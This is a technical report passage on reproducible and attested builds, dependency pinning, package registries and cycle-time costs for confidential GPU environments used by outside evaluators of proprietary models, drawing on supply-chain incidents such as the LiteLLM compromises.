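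Two developers estimated how much work it takes to make builds reproducible. One assigned a full-time employee, who spent five to six weeks making the build independent of its folder, adding an automatic check, and writing a script that let users reproduce the result. The other, whose team made reproducibility a release requirement, estimated the effort at perhaps 5% to 10% over the years, with some full months spent on nothing else.

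These recollections come from a small group, with 13 responses to the researchers' 62 invitations. They still suggest that a weight owner and a research team who expect to share a base image for a year could reasonably spend six weeks making its build reproducible. For a two-week evaluation, the preparation would take longer than the research. A longer project would also need to keep the build reproducible each time someone upgraded a library.

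### A GPU research image

The software in a research image is harder to trace than most of what Wilde and colleagues rebuilt. NVIDIA publishes the source of its Linux kernel modules, but it distributes as binaries the GPU's firmware and the CUDA libraries, which programs use to access the GPU. Nobody outside the company can rebuild these from source. An owner can fix them by hash so that every session uses the same files, but has to trust NVIDIA about their contents. The owner already trusts NVIDIA to make the GPU and protect its signing keys, and using these binaries extends that trust to a large amount of code that the owner cannot read.

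PyTorch is open source, but most researchers install it as a wheel, a prebuilt Python package. Its CUDA wheels contain compiled C++ and GPU code, and there is little published evidence on whether outsiders can rebuild them bit for bit. The nearest current measurement, in *No Snake Oil* (2026), covers much simpler Python packages, which were rebuilt with two tools, macaron and oss-rebuild, and compared with the wheels on PyPI, the public Python package store. Macaron reproduced 1,092 of 7,106 releases (15.4%), and oss-rebuild reproduced 1,131 of 5,908 (19.1%).

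These rates cover only wheels that run on any platform. Packages with code compiled for a particular processor or GPU have more ways to differ, so their rates could well be lower. When a rebuilt wheel doesn't match, the cause is often something other than the Python code. Among the releases that both tools rebuilt, the Python source matched the published wheel in 83.9% of macaron's rebuilds and 93.8% of oss-rebuild's. An owner could therefore compare the source files inside a pure-Python wheel even when the wheel's hash doesn't match. That comparison doesn't work for compiled files, which make up most of PyTorch's size.

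Researchers sometimes write their own compiled extensions, for example to speed up an operation on activations. By default, PyTorch's extension builder compiles for the GPU models it finds on the build machine. If the team builds on a workstation and the owner builds on a server with a different GPU, they get different binaries from the same source. Setting the list of GPU models explicitly removes this difference, but both sides also need the same compiler, CUDA version and build folder.

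The file that changes most often, probe.py, is the easiest to trace because it goes into the image uncompiled, so the image contains the same file that the owner read. If the owner has every other component, identified by hash, and the tool that assembles the image is deterministic, the owner can change one character in probe.py, reassemble the image, and calculate the new root hash r′ without help from the team. This works even if PyTorch isn't reproducible, because the owner copies the existing PyTorch files into the image instead of rebuilding them. The owner can therefore trace the research code to source, but can trace PyTorch only to a particular binary.

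Assembly still has to be deterministic. The usual tool for creating a dm-verity hash tree adds a random salt unless the builder supplies one, so by default two runs on the same files give different root hashes. Poll and Meyer recommend pinning the distribution's packages with a lock file, which the next section covers. They also recommend assembling images in a sandbox with Nix, Bazel or mkosi, a tool that makes operating-system images from distribution packages. They advise against using Dockerfiles for this.

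An owner can record how far each layer can be traced back to source code. *Reproducibility*, a page in an online guide to confidential computing, grades each layer separately, from opaque binaries with no source to builds that anyone can repeat. It gives Amazon's virtual-machine firmware the top grade. Microsoft has published the source of OpenHCL, a privileged layer beneath its confidential virtual machines, but customers can't reproduce the production version. In a research image, probe.py could get the top grade and the CUDA libraries the lowest.

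### Building inside an enclave

When a build can't be made reproducible, the owner can ask for evidence of how the binary was built. The compiler can run inside an enclave, and the hardware then signs a statement that the binary came from a particular source. Hugenroth and colleagues call this an attestable build. Nobody has to repeat the build, so it can contain timestamps and random identifiers.

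The system starts a fresh enclave from a public image with a known measurement M. A small program in the enclave, the Enclave Client, starts a sandbox, which downloads the source code and reports its hash C. The Enclave Client accepts C only once. The sandbox then runs the build and reports the hash A of the finished file, and the Enclave Client has the hardware sign M, C and A together. A recipient of the file checks the signature, confirms that M belongs to a genuine build enclave, compares C with the hash of the source code they have read, and compares A with the file's hash.

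The sandbox is necessary because a build can run any code its author wants. Without the sandbox, a malicious build script could take over the enclave after launch and replace C with the hash of harmless source. Inside the sandbox, the script cannot reach the Enclave Client's record. It can still report a false A, but the recipient would notice that A doesn't match the file.

Hugenroth and colleagues tested the system on nine small targets, including five Debian packages that Debian's developers had not managed to make reproducible, and on two large ones, the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler from the LLVM project. All of them built without changes to their source code. Starting the enclave took 42 seconds on average. Building all eleven in sequence took 1 hour 34 minutes in the enclave, 14% longer than the 1 hour 22 minutes on an ordinary machine. With gVisor, a stricter sandbox that intercepts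 every request a program makes to the operating system, the builds took 2 hours 14 minutes. Clang alone took 54 minutes on the ordinary machine, 63 in the enclave, and 79 in the enclave with gVisor.

The stricter figures are the relevant ones for research code, because the owner has to assume that the research team's build scripts might be hostile. The start-up delay matters more for small builds, where it can exceed the compile time. The system's developers suggest keeping enclaves started and waiting to avoid this delay. Their prototype runs on AWS Nitro Enclaves, so the timings may differ on TDX or SEV-SNP.

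An attested build can give the weight owner the reference value without requiring the owner to compile anything or trust the team's build server. Suppose a researcher adds a compiled extension. A build enclave compiles it and assembles the image. The owner reads the source, checks the signed statement linking it to the image's hash, and uses the image to calculate the register values that the research enclave should report.

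### Kettle and attested Nix builds

Arko and Asad describe Kettle, an open-source system from their company, Confidential.ai, which applies the same idea to virtual machines on SEV-SNP and TDX. Before the build, Kettle hashes the source, dependencies and compiler, and combines the hashes in a tree with a single root. After the build, it writes a provenance document that records this root, the hashes of the output files, and build details. It puts a SHA-256 hash of the document in the first 32 bytes of the report's free data field, so if the document is changed later, it will no longer match the report. The rest of the field holds a random number from whoever requested the build.

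Kettle also lets a requester build without showing the source to the machine's operator. The requester first checks the virtual machine's attestation, then sends the source over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine. This would protect a researcher's test questions from a cloud company. The weight owner would still want someone to read the source, perhaps an auditor whom both sides accept. In an earlier version of their paper, Hugenroth and colleagues suggest that auditors could sign log entries vouching for a particular source snapshot, so the owner could rely on the auditor's judgement without seeing the code.

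Kettle doesn't yet run the build in an inner sandbox. Arko and Asad list this as future work and say that their chain of evidence holds without it. That is less reassuring if the owner distrusts the build script. A script that gained full control of the machine could write a false provenance document and request a report for it, and the launch measurement would still match that of a genuine Kettle release. The paper gives no build times, so it is hard to say how Kettle would affect a researcher's daily work.

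In *Hardware-Attested Nix Builds*, Arni (2025), of the build service garnix, describes two ways to run Nix builds in an enclave as well. The simpler one puts a whole Nix build server in an attested virtual machine and signs the hashes of each build's input and output. But a build could escape its sandbox and interfere with another build or attack the server process. The second method runs each build in its own minimal virtual machine, containing little more than the build script and its dependencies, and signs the hashes of the build instructions, dependencies and output.

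The second method is safer but slower and more expensive. Arni says the virtual machines take a long time to start, and he didn't expect to offer the method to all customers soon. In May 2026, garnix announced that it was shutting down its service and releasing the code, so a research team would have to run the system itself.

### Whether attestation needs reproducibility

Remote attestation is "worthless" without reproducible builds, as Poll and Meyer put it in the subtitle of their talk, if the owner has only a vendor's word for what a hash represents. Wilde and colleagues show how common that is. The claim is too strong as a general rule because an attested build also lets the owner connect the hash with source code.

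However, the owner who accepts an attested build also has to know that M, the measurement of the build enclave, belongs to an honest builder. If another attested build produced that builder, the same question applies to the earlier build, so the sequence has to end with something people can rebuild themselves. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend making the first build image reproducible but leave this to later work. Arko and Asad say that each Kettle release is already reproducible, and that anyone can rebuild the virtual machine's image and check its measurement. The build system's image still has to be reproducible, but it changes only with each release, so this is much easier than reproducing an image that changes ten times a day.

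Unlike reproducible builds, attested builds also depend on the security of the hardware. Someone who extracts a signing key from a single processor can sign false statements about any build. This is another reason to follow Arni's advice and accept evidence only from machines in trusted hands. Running a reproducible build in enclaves from several manufacturers can also expose a forgery, because a forged result from one would differ from the others.

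Hugenroth and colleagues argue that a broken enclave is manageable because people can revoke the affected files and rebuild them. This is reasonable for ordinary software, but it helps a weight owner much less, because revoking a falsely certified image doesn't recover weights it has already copied out. An owner protecting a valuable model therefore has good reason to prefer a reproducible build where one is possible.

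The experience of several projects suggests that whole virtual machines can be built reproducibly, although one developer interviewed by Wilde and colleagues calls this "clearly infeasible" because they contain so much software. *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025) notes that the developers of Tails, a privacy-focused operating system, announced reproducible system images in 2017. Poll and Meyer built reproducible images for confidential virtual machines, and these became the basis for images in two projects, Constellation and Confidential Containers. Wilde and colleagues reproduced four of the 14 commercial SEV-SNP deployments from public instructions, a higher rate than the six of 65 for SGX, but with so few projects the difference could be chance.

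The developer's pessimism has some basis, though. Debian took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image, and 2% of packages in its 2023 release still weren't reproducible. When Wilde and colleagues rebuilt the TDX version of Secret Network, the initial measurement and one run-time register matched, but the other three did not, and the researchers never learned why. A weight owner who compares all five values would have to reject that machine.

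A GPU research image is harder still to reproduce because it includes closed components such as the CUDA libraries, which neither the owner nor the research team can build from source. A more realistic goal is to assemble the image reproducibly from binaries with known hashes, use attested builds for extensions that the team compiles itself, and have the owner read the Python code that is copied in unchanged. The owner would then know the source of everything the researcher wrote, but only which packages the gigabytes of PyTorch and CUDA files came from.

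## Pinned dependencies and approved-package registries

A team can assemble an image from known binaries only if it decides in advance which binaries to use, and ordinary installation commands leave that choice open. Suppose the team's Dockerfile contains these lines:

```
FROM python:3.12
RUN pip install torch transformers
COPY probe.py /app/
```

pip is Python's standard package installer, and Transformers is a library of ready-made model architectures. The second line gives no version numbers, so pip asks PyPI which releases exist and picks the newest that suits the machine. It then reads which other packages each release needs. These requirements are usually ranges, such as version 1.17 or later, and pip normally takes the newest release in the range. It repeats this for the packages that those packages need, so a command that names two packages can install dozens.

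If the maintainer of any one of them publishes a new release during the next week, the same Dockerfile produces different files, which change the image digest and the measurement. The first line can also change the result, because the publisher of `python:3.12` sometimes moves that tag to a new image. Docker makes these changes hard to notice because it reuses the stored result of a command whose text hasn't changed. A researcher who rebuilds on the same workstation gets last week's packages, while the weight owner, building on a clean server, gets today's.

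Even when PyTorch is pinned to an exact version, the packages it depends on can still change. Many people don't specify exact versions at all. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that gives programs a common interface to many companies' models. People downloaded these versions more than 119,000 times in about two and a half hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) estimates from this that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs were unpinned and fetched the newest version. The estimate is rough because it assumes people were installing the library at its usual weekly rate.

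### Lock files and hash checking

A lock file lists every package in an environment, including indirect dependencies, with an exact version and the hash of the archive to download. pip's *Secure installs* has a sample entry, shown here with one of its two hashes:

```
FooProject == 1.2 \
  --hash=sha256:2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824
```

If an attacker has replaced the file for version 1.2 on the server, pip downloads the replacement, computes its SHA-256 hash and compares it with the one in the lock file. The two differ, so pip stops with an error before installing the package, and the image build fails. Without the hash, pip would have installed the replacement, because its name and version are correct.

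PyPI also supplies a hash with each download link, but checking it only catches damaged downloads, because someone who can replace a file on the server can also replace its hash. To detect tampering, the team needs to check the download against a hash it already holds. If the requirements file includes a hash for any package, pip checks every package and rejects any without a hash or an exact version, including dependencies the file doesn't list. Otherwise, an attacker could get in through a single unchecked package.

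A list of versions without hashes, such as the output of `pip freeze`, offers weaker protection than one with hashes. A release can include several files, and until recently a maintainer could add more years later. Someone who stole the maintainer's credentials could therefore have added a malicious file to an old, trusted release. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, though it knew of no attacks that had exploited the gap.

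Researchers rarely write hashes by hand. uv, a package manager from Astral, reads a project's loose requirements, works out exact versions and writes them to a lock file called uv.lock. According to Astral's *Locking and syncing*, a new release on PyPI doesn't make this file outdated. A locked version changes only if the researcher asks for an upgrade or edits the requirements to exclude that version. The command `uv lock --upgrade-package transformers` upgrades Transformers and keeps the other locked versions unless they conflict with the upgrade.

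uv also updates the lock file without being asked. If a researcher adds a package to the requirements and starts a program with `uv run`, uv locks and installs the package first. This is convenient on a workstation, but an image for a weight owner should contain only what the owner has approved. Building with the `--locked` option makes uv stop with an error if the lock file no longer matches the requirements. The similar `--frozen` option skips that check and uses the lock file as it stands.

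A lock file lets the owner see why a measurement changed. If the researcher has only moved a hook, uv.lock is unchanged and the owner has one changed line to read. If the researcher has upgraded Transformers, comparing the old and new lock files shows which other packages changed with it. The owner must still build the image from the locked packages to calculate the reference value, because the hardware measures the installed files, not the lock file.

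Python lock files don't cover system libraries that a Dockerfile installs with apt, the Debian and Ubuntu package manager, which also installs the newest available version. Builders can pin these libraries by installing from a dated snapshot of the distribution's archive.

### Wheels, source packages and image digests

PyPI offers many packages both as prebuilt wheels and as source packages. A source package contains code and build instructions that pip has to run. Wheels and source packages have different hashes, and a package with compiled code normally has a separate wheel for each platform.

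Hash checking can cause false alarms. A researcher can start a lock file from the hashes pip prints for the packages it fetches, but pip prints only the hash of the file it prefers on that machine. If the researcher does this on a Mac and the team builds the image on Linux, pip may download a different wheel and report a mismatch, even though nobody tampered with the package. The lock file needs a hash for every file that the team may install.

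The hash of a source package fixes what goes into the build but not what comes out, because pip compiles the code with whatever tools the machine has. The build instructions can also run any code their author likes. *Use “pip install” safely* recommends a command that avoids source packages altogether:

```
python -m pip install --require-hashes --no-deps --only-binary :all: -r requirements/app.txt
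```

The `--no-deps` option stops pip from adding packages that the file doesn't list, and `--only-binary :all:` restricts it to wheels. If a package exists only as source, the team has to compile it into a wheel first and list that wheel's hash.

Container images need pinning too. On 21 October 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM for the second time. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the tags `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` pointed to a malicious image from 11:46 to 14:20 UTC. An image built from one of those tags during that time would have included the malware, even if the Dockerfile checked the hash of every Python package it added. Specifying the digest of an earlier image in the Dockerfile would have prevented this, but new builds would also miss security fixes to the base image until someone changed the digest.

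### Pinned packages can still be malicious

Pinning guarantees that a team installs the same code as before, but not that the code is safe. The two LiteLLM attacks show how much protection pinning gives.

In March, the attackers obtained publishing credentials through a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used in their release process, and published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that the malware in version 1.82.7 ran only if a program imported the affected file. Version 1.82.8 put it in a .pth file, which Python processes whenever it starts, so installing the package was enough to trigger it. Restricting pip to wheels doesn't prevent this, since a wheel can contain a .pth file.

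The company FutureSearch discovered the malware partly by accident. A plugin in the code editor Cursor had installed LiteLLM as an indirect dependency, and a bug in the malware made it start copies of itself until the machine ran out of memory. According to *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026), the malware would otherwise have run silently.

LiteLLM's developers had tightened their release process by October. They signed their images, published from a private repository and allowed only an account tied to one office laptop to publish, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. Attackers used tokens from three engineers' GitHub accounts to point the release process at a repository named Berri-AI/litellm instead of the genuine BerriAI/litellm, and the process produced signed packages containing malware. The official source for that version on GitHub was clean, so a weight owner who read it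 and checked the signature would have found nothing wrong.

A team with a lock file from the previous day would have kept installing the older, clean version during both attacks. A team that upgraded LiteLLM while the malicious version was available would have recorded that version with its correct hash, and later installs would have passed the hash check. Those installs would have failed once PyPI removed the file, unless the team had already copied it into a private registry or an image.

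PyPI therefore recommends waiting before installing new releases, a practice called a dependency cooldown. A uv user can set `exclude-newer = "P3D"` to ignore anything published in the last three days. This would have blocked both attacks, since the malicious versions were on PyPI for 2 hours 32 minutes in March and 1 hour 44 minutes in October. It would not have blocked the XZ Utils attack, which went undiscovered for about five weeks. A cooldown also relies on other people installing the release sooner and noticing a problem, and it has to allow exceptions for urgent security fixes.

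The October malware searched for cloud logins, SSH keys and saved browser passwords. It would find few of these in a sealed machine that holds only a model and research code, but probably many on the team's workstation, where someone installs the packages first. Malware written to steal weights could enter the image in the same way. Any package that runs in the same Python process as the model can read the weights as easily as the researcher's hook can.

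### How an approved-package registry works

An approved-package registry adds a review before installation. Data Safe Haven, an open-source system from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, lets organisations set up secure environments for sensitive data. Under its *Software approval policy*, a researcher who wants a package opens a request and answers questions about whether the package is the most widely supported one for the purpose, what it makes possible, and what risks it or its dependencies might bring.

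A member of the project team reviews the request, looking for packages whose names imitate better-known ones, ways a user could gain extra permissions, and data hidden in a package, since anyone can upload data to PyPI without review. The reviewer must explain any rejection. If the reviewer accepts the request, someone adds the package to a shared list, and the administrators of each running environment then decide whether to adopt the new list.

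Some operators scan packages instead of reviewing each by hand. HIC, a health-data service in Dundee, runs a server that researchers use as if it were CRAN, the main public repository for R packages. When a researcher requests a package, the server downloads it from CRAN, scans it for malware and passes it on. HIC's *How to install an R package from CRAN within the TRE* calls this "far faster" than the manual approval it replaced. But scanners that look for known malware can't catch new malware until someone reports it. In March, PyPI received the first report about LiteLLM 1 hour 19 minutes after the malicious upload.

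A registry may also store approved packages on an internal server, called a mirror, so the research machine never has to contact the internet. NHS England does this in its environment for patient data. Researchers check a text file of available packages and versions, then run pip with an option that points it to the internal server. NHS England's *Installing software packages* advises emailing a service desk if a package is missing.

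Registries differ in what they let through:

| Type | What researchers can install | Would it have blocked the LiteLLM malware? |
|---|---|---|
| Full mirror | Everything in the public store, including new releases | No, unless a scan caught it |
| Delayed mirror | Everything older than a set age | Yes, if the delay was longer than the time to discovery |
| Allowlist of names | Any version of an approved package | No, if LiteLLM was on the list |
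| Allowlist of versions and hashes | Only the approved files | Yes, unless the reviewer had approved the malicious version |

An allowlist can therefore restrict which packages users install without restricting which versions. Data Safe Haven's *Managing allowlists* describes a plain text file with one package name per line and no versions or hashes. The administrator also has to list dependencies, so the example for R contains eight names for a user who wants only three packages. Listing versions would be safer, but someone would have to review each upgrade. Operators of secure environments discussed sharing one list but left versioning as an open question, according to notes in RSE TRE Community's *Safety and security of Python and R package import into TREs* (2023).

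A weight owner also has to decide when researchers may use the registry. The measurement usually doesn't cover packages installed in a running enclave, so if researchers install them there, the owner has to trust whoever runs the registry. A lock file in the measured image reduces that reliance if packages can only be added through a measured installer that rejects any file whose hash isn't listed. But allowing a new package then means changing the lock file, which changes the measurement.

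### Package rules in secure health-data environments

Secure environments for health records, often called trusted research environments (TREs), have faced similar conflicts between control and convenience for years. The Turing Institute's rules depend on how sensitive the data are. Under Data Safe Haven's *Turing security configuration*, researchers in a Tier 2 environment can install any package from PyPI or CRAN, while those in Tier 3, which is for more sensitive data, can install only packages on an agreed list.

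The Data Safe Haven team considers the risk from third-party packages low, partly because other safeguards are in place and partly because it assumes that approved researchers are trustworthy. A weight owner may not want to assume this of an outside team. The operators noted in 2023 that an allowlist wouldn't help much against a dishonest researcher, who could type malicious code directly into the environment. They also asked whether a mirror's contents would matter at all if the environment had tight enough controls on what left it.

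OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English patient records, has stricter rules. Researchers write their code against dummy data, and the platform runs it on the real records inside fixed container images. Researchers can't install packages from the internet in these images, so OpenSAFELY's developers have to add each package to the shared image. According to OpenSAFELY's *Requesting new libraries*, a request should include a link, a reason and any particular version needed. The developers consider the package's quality and relevance, how many new dependencies it adds, and whether it needs other software in the image.

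Adding one package to a shared image can affect everyone who uses it. In *Updated packages in R image* (2023), OpenSAFELY's developers reported that adding a single package had forced them to upgrade others, including readr from version 1.3.1 to 2.1.4, and warned that existing code might break. In a confidential GPU environment, the updated image would also have a new digest, so the weight owner would have to approve it again for every project that used it. Separate images for each project would avoid this but give the owner more images to review.

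OpenSAFELY lets researchers copy a small package, or just the functions they need, into their own project. This works only if the code has few dependencies, and it puts third-party code in the research code instead of the reviewed image. A weight owner who reviewed packages carefully but skimmed research code could miss it.

Operators publish few figures on how long approval takes. For the research environment of Genes & Health, a British genetics study, *How to get new software installed* gives an estimate of "a few days to a week". The same process covers packages that researchers have written themselves. NHS England appears to add packages in batches, and its *Secure Data Environment roadmap* listed one new Python package and eight new R packages in April 2025. The Data Safe Haven policy and OpenSAFELY's instructions give no approval times. A request that took a week would use up half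 of a two-week evaluation.

Users complain about these procedures, though the evidence is thin. In *Trusted Research Environment Survey 2024*, Welpton (2025) reports that, after getting access, researchers found the rules for importing material and exporting results the most unclear and bureaucratic part of the work. That finding covers all imports, not only packages. *Managing software/package install and licences on secure environments without internet access* (RSE TRE Community, 2022), a set of notes from a 2022 meeting, includes a comment that researchers "put up with the limitations" because they have no other way to reach the data. Outside evaluators of a proprietary model would be in much the same position.

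Some environments let researchers bring their own software in bulk. EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, encourages long-running projects to build and import containers, and it can also accept whole virtual machines. Its staff found that complex software took up too much of their time, and that users were generally happy to accept the risk of importing it. Genomics England's *How to request software installation within the Research Environment* also recommends that researchers first try installing software themselves or using containers, and request installation as a fallback. The weight owner has less reason to accept this arrangement, because a leak would harm the owner more than the researcher who chose the software.

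### A model that needs an unreleased library

Package rules cause the most trouble when a model has a new architecture. Most researchers run open models through an inference library, such as Transformers or vLLM, which contains code for each architecture it supports. The library can't load a model with a new kind of layer until someone adds that code. Support often appears in the project's public repository or in a developer's own copy of it days or weeks before a release, so the researcher has to install the library from GitHub.

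Most of the methods in this section stop working when a package comes from outside the main registries. NHS England can't mirror packages from GitHub. The Australian Bureau of Statistics requires separate security screening for packages from outside CRAN and PyPI, according to its *Requesting code and packages* (2023). A registry with a cooldown would delay even an official release by a few days, unless the operator made an exception.

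By default, pip's hash-checking mode also can't be used with packages installed directly from a repository. Version 26.2 added `--no-require-hashes`, which allows this by checking only the packages that have hashes. uv's strictest mode rejects packages from Git repositories, such as those on GitHub. In its normal mode, uv records the exact commit, a saved version of the source with its own hash. This pins the source, although Git usually relies on SHA-1, a hash function that pip excludes from its own checks as too weak. Recording the commit doesn't pin the compiled files, and an inference library may contain a lot of compiled GPU code.

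The team can get around this by compiling one commit into a wheel, ideally in an attested build enclave, storing the wheel in a private registry and adding its hash to the lock file. The owner reviews the changes since the last official release, which may run to thousands of lines by many contributors, mostly unrelated to the new model. Early support for an architecture also tends to have bugs. Each time the library's developers fix one that affects the results, the team has to build another wheel and the owner has more to review.

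A new library may need a newer PyTorch, which may need newer CUDA libraries and then a newer GPU driver. The driver is the riskiest of these to change, as the crash in CENSUS's tests showed, because it has to work with the GPU's confidential-computing mode. A researcher who only wants to load one model may therefore have to wait for a new base image.

If the model is proprietary, the weight owner may have to supply the library, because no public version would support a secret architecture. The owner could deliver it as a compiled package with a known hash, which the team could add to its lock file. But the researcher would then be running code they can't read alongside test questions they want to keep secret, and the hash would confirm only that the code hadn't changed.

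## How often research code changes and what each new image costs

A research team may replace its inference library, which is a large change, only a few times in a project, but it changes its own files much more often. The weight owner's checks become a serious obstacle if the team produces new versions faster than those versions can reach the model.

### A week of changes

Suppose a team spends a week testing whether a model can find security flaws, and whether its activations show that it has detected the test. The researchers rewrite the prompts because the model misreads the task. They fix the scorer, which marks the answers, because it rejects correct answers in an unexpected format. They change the agent scaffold, which lets the model run commands and retry after an error, because it stops the model too early. To study the activations, they move hooks between layers and train probes,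 small classifiers that read one property from a model's internal values.

Most of these edits are a few lines long. Rewording a prompt also changes the measurement if the prompt is in the measured image. Probes are more awkward because training one produces a new file of weights even if the training script hasn't changed.

Commercial software gives a rough idea of how often research code changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In April 2026, the average developer made 150 commits over about 15 active days, or roughly ten saved versions a day, up from under six in early 2025. Researchers probably run more versions than that, since they often run code several times between commits, and notebook cells may never be committed.

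Libraries also change during a project. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) used vLLM 0.21.0 and 0.22.0 over several weeks of data collection, along with an official release and a modified copy of SGLang, another inference library. New hardware can force an upgrade too. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) needed a newer vLLM image for NVIDIA's B300 because the build used on another Blackwell GPU would not run on it.

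Outside evaluators have little time for delays. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week of access before release. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new methods, build their own scaffolds or repeat failed tests, so they rely on existing tools and tend to find only obvious problems. If every new image took a working day to approve and start, a week of access would allow at most five versions of the code.

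### AI-written code and human reviewers

AI agents increase the number of versions that need approval. At the company that He and colleagues studied, management set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues can review before it is merged into the shared code. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of pull requests, according to the company's labels. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

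The company coped mainly by reducing human review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, He and colleagues found that AI-written ones took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a decision.

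This evidence comes from one company with unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories, and He et al. regard its gains as an upper bound. Earlier studies disagree about whether AI speeds developers up, and one found experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with it. Research code may also differ from commercial code. But a weight owner is worse off than this company in one respect, because it can't leave a third of the changes unread on the grounds that colleagues wrote them.

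### The cycle-time formula

The cycle time T is the time between finishing an edit and seeing its result:

T = t_build + t_review + t_boot + t_load + t_run

Here t_boot covers starting the enclave, attesting it and releasing the key, and t_load is the time to put the weights on the GPU. If each edit depends on the previous result, a working day of length D allows

N = ⌊D / T⌋

complete cycles, where the brackets mean rounding down.

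The attestation part of t_boot can involve more than one verifier. Red Hat's *Protect data offloaded to GPU-accelerated environments with OpenShift sandboxed containers* (2026) describes a set-up in which the key broker's attestation service checks the processor's evidence itself but forwards the GPU's evidence to a service that NVIDIA runs. The broker then applies a separate policy before releasing the key.

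None of this needs much computation. Red Hat also provides a tool that calculates the reference values for a given configuration, but the owner still has to decide whether to accept them.

### Boot and attestation times

The most complete timings are in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025), which used an SEV-SNP processor with an H100 GPU. An ordinary virtual machine took about 6.5 seconds to start and a confidential one about 18. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent's code 1.6. Starting the confidential machine and attesting all three took about 44 seconds. The boot time excludes measured boot, which a weight owner would want.

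Smaller machines start faster. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* reports that a pod took 8.85 seconds to start in its own confidential virtual machine and 6.25 seconds in a shared one. Producing a signed report took about 24 milliseconds, not counting the time to reach the verifier. These tests used no GPU, and their tiny images were already on the machine. A research image with gigabytes of libraries should take longer to start. Asad and Grunseid's GPU benchmark excluded start-up and attestation.

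A team may also have to reboot when its code hasn't changed. Asad and Grunseid rebooted before each measurement because earlier programs could leave a confidential GPU in a state that slowed later ones. Without a reboot, one run showed a 16% slowdown on a workload whose real slowdown was 2%.

### Loading the weights

In confidential mode, the time it takes to load a model depends heavily on the loader. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, onto a B300. The default loader took 287 seconds, and one they had adapted to confidential mode took 8.4 seconds. Each figure comes from a single run, but a 34-fold difference is too large to be ordinary variation. Yin and Wang both work at Phala, which helps develop dstack.

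The encrypted path between the processor and the GPU slows loading. An ordinary program can send about 55 GB/s to a B300, but in confidential mode a single CUDA context (a program's session with the GPU) sends about 11 GB/s. Each transfer also has a fixed set-up time, so a loader that sends many small pieces is especially slow. The adapted loader opens several contexts at once. It keeps them ready because creating contexts for eight workers takes 5.2 seconds.

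Asad and Grunseid measured a similar speed on a B200, about 10 GB/s. Adding processor threads within one context didn't help, and with 16 threads the speed fell to 5.4 GB/s. They conclude that going faster requires spreading the transfer across GPUs. Yin and Wang reached about 34 GB/s on a single GPU by using separate contexts. At 10 GB/s per GPU, a terabyte of weights spread over eight GPUs could take about 13 seconds to transfer, if storage and decryption kept up.

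The older H100 has the same problem. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, repeatedly swapped models of 16 to 27 GB in and out of one GPU. Loading was significantly slower in confidential mode, and throughput was 45% to 70% higher without it. Their loading times exclude starting PyTorch, which researchers would also have to wait for after a reboot. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) leaves comparing cold and already loaded models to future work.

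### An eight-hour day

The example below assumes round numbers: 10 minutes to build the image, 5 to boot and attest, 3 to load and 2 to run the experiment. The boot time is well above Bodea and colleagues' 44 seconds, to allow for a larger image, measured boot and more GPUs. The loading time is between Yin and Wang's two results.

Without review, a cycle takes 20 minutes, so 24 fit in an eight-hour day. If the owner takes four hours to review each change, a cycle takes 260 minutes and only one fits. If the model stays loaded and only the script changes, each cycle is a two-minute run and 240 fit. These two-minute cycles require running new code without restarting the enclave, which a measured sandbox might allow.

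| Assumption changed | Minutes per cycle | Full cycles in 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 24 |
| Boot and attest in 1 minute | 16 | 30 |
| Load in 5 minutes | 22 | 21 |
| Build in 1 minute | 11 | 43 |
| Run for 60 minutes | 78 | 6 |
| Review for 15 minutes | 35 | 13 |
| Review for 4 hours | 260 | 1 |
| Review for 4 hours, with no time for build, boot or loading | 242 | 1 |
| Model stays loaded, run for 2 minutes | 2 | 240 |
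| Model stays loaded, run for 60 minutes | 60 | 8 |

Human review has by far the largest effect. Even if every machine step before the run took no time, a second four-hour review would push the work four minutes past the end of the day. The cryptographic check has very little effect. Bodea and colleagues' figure of 8.3 seconds for attesting the platform is less than 1% of a 20-minute cycle, and a four-hour review takes about 1,700 times as long.

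Reloading the model also takes longer than the attestation check, but only with ordinary software. Yin and Wang's default loader took about 35 times as long as the check, while their adapted loader took about as long as the check. The comparison is rough because the tests ran on different machines. Under the assumptions here, rebuilding the image takes longer than booting or loading, so a team that can't keep the model loaded should start by making the build faster.

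Attestation could become slow if the machine hashes all the weights at every start. Attesting the model took Bodea and colleagues 15.6 seconds, probably for the model in their main tests, which is about 8 GB. At the same speed, a terabyte of weights would take about half an hour. The owner can avoid repeating the hashing by caching the result or by using encryption that detects changes as the machine decrypts each block.

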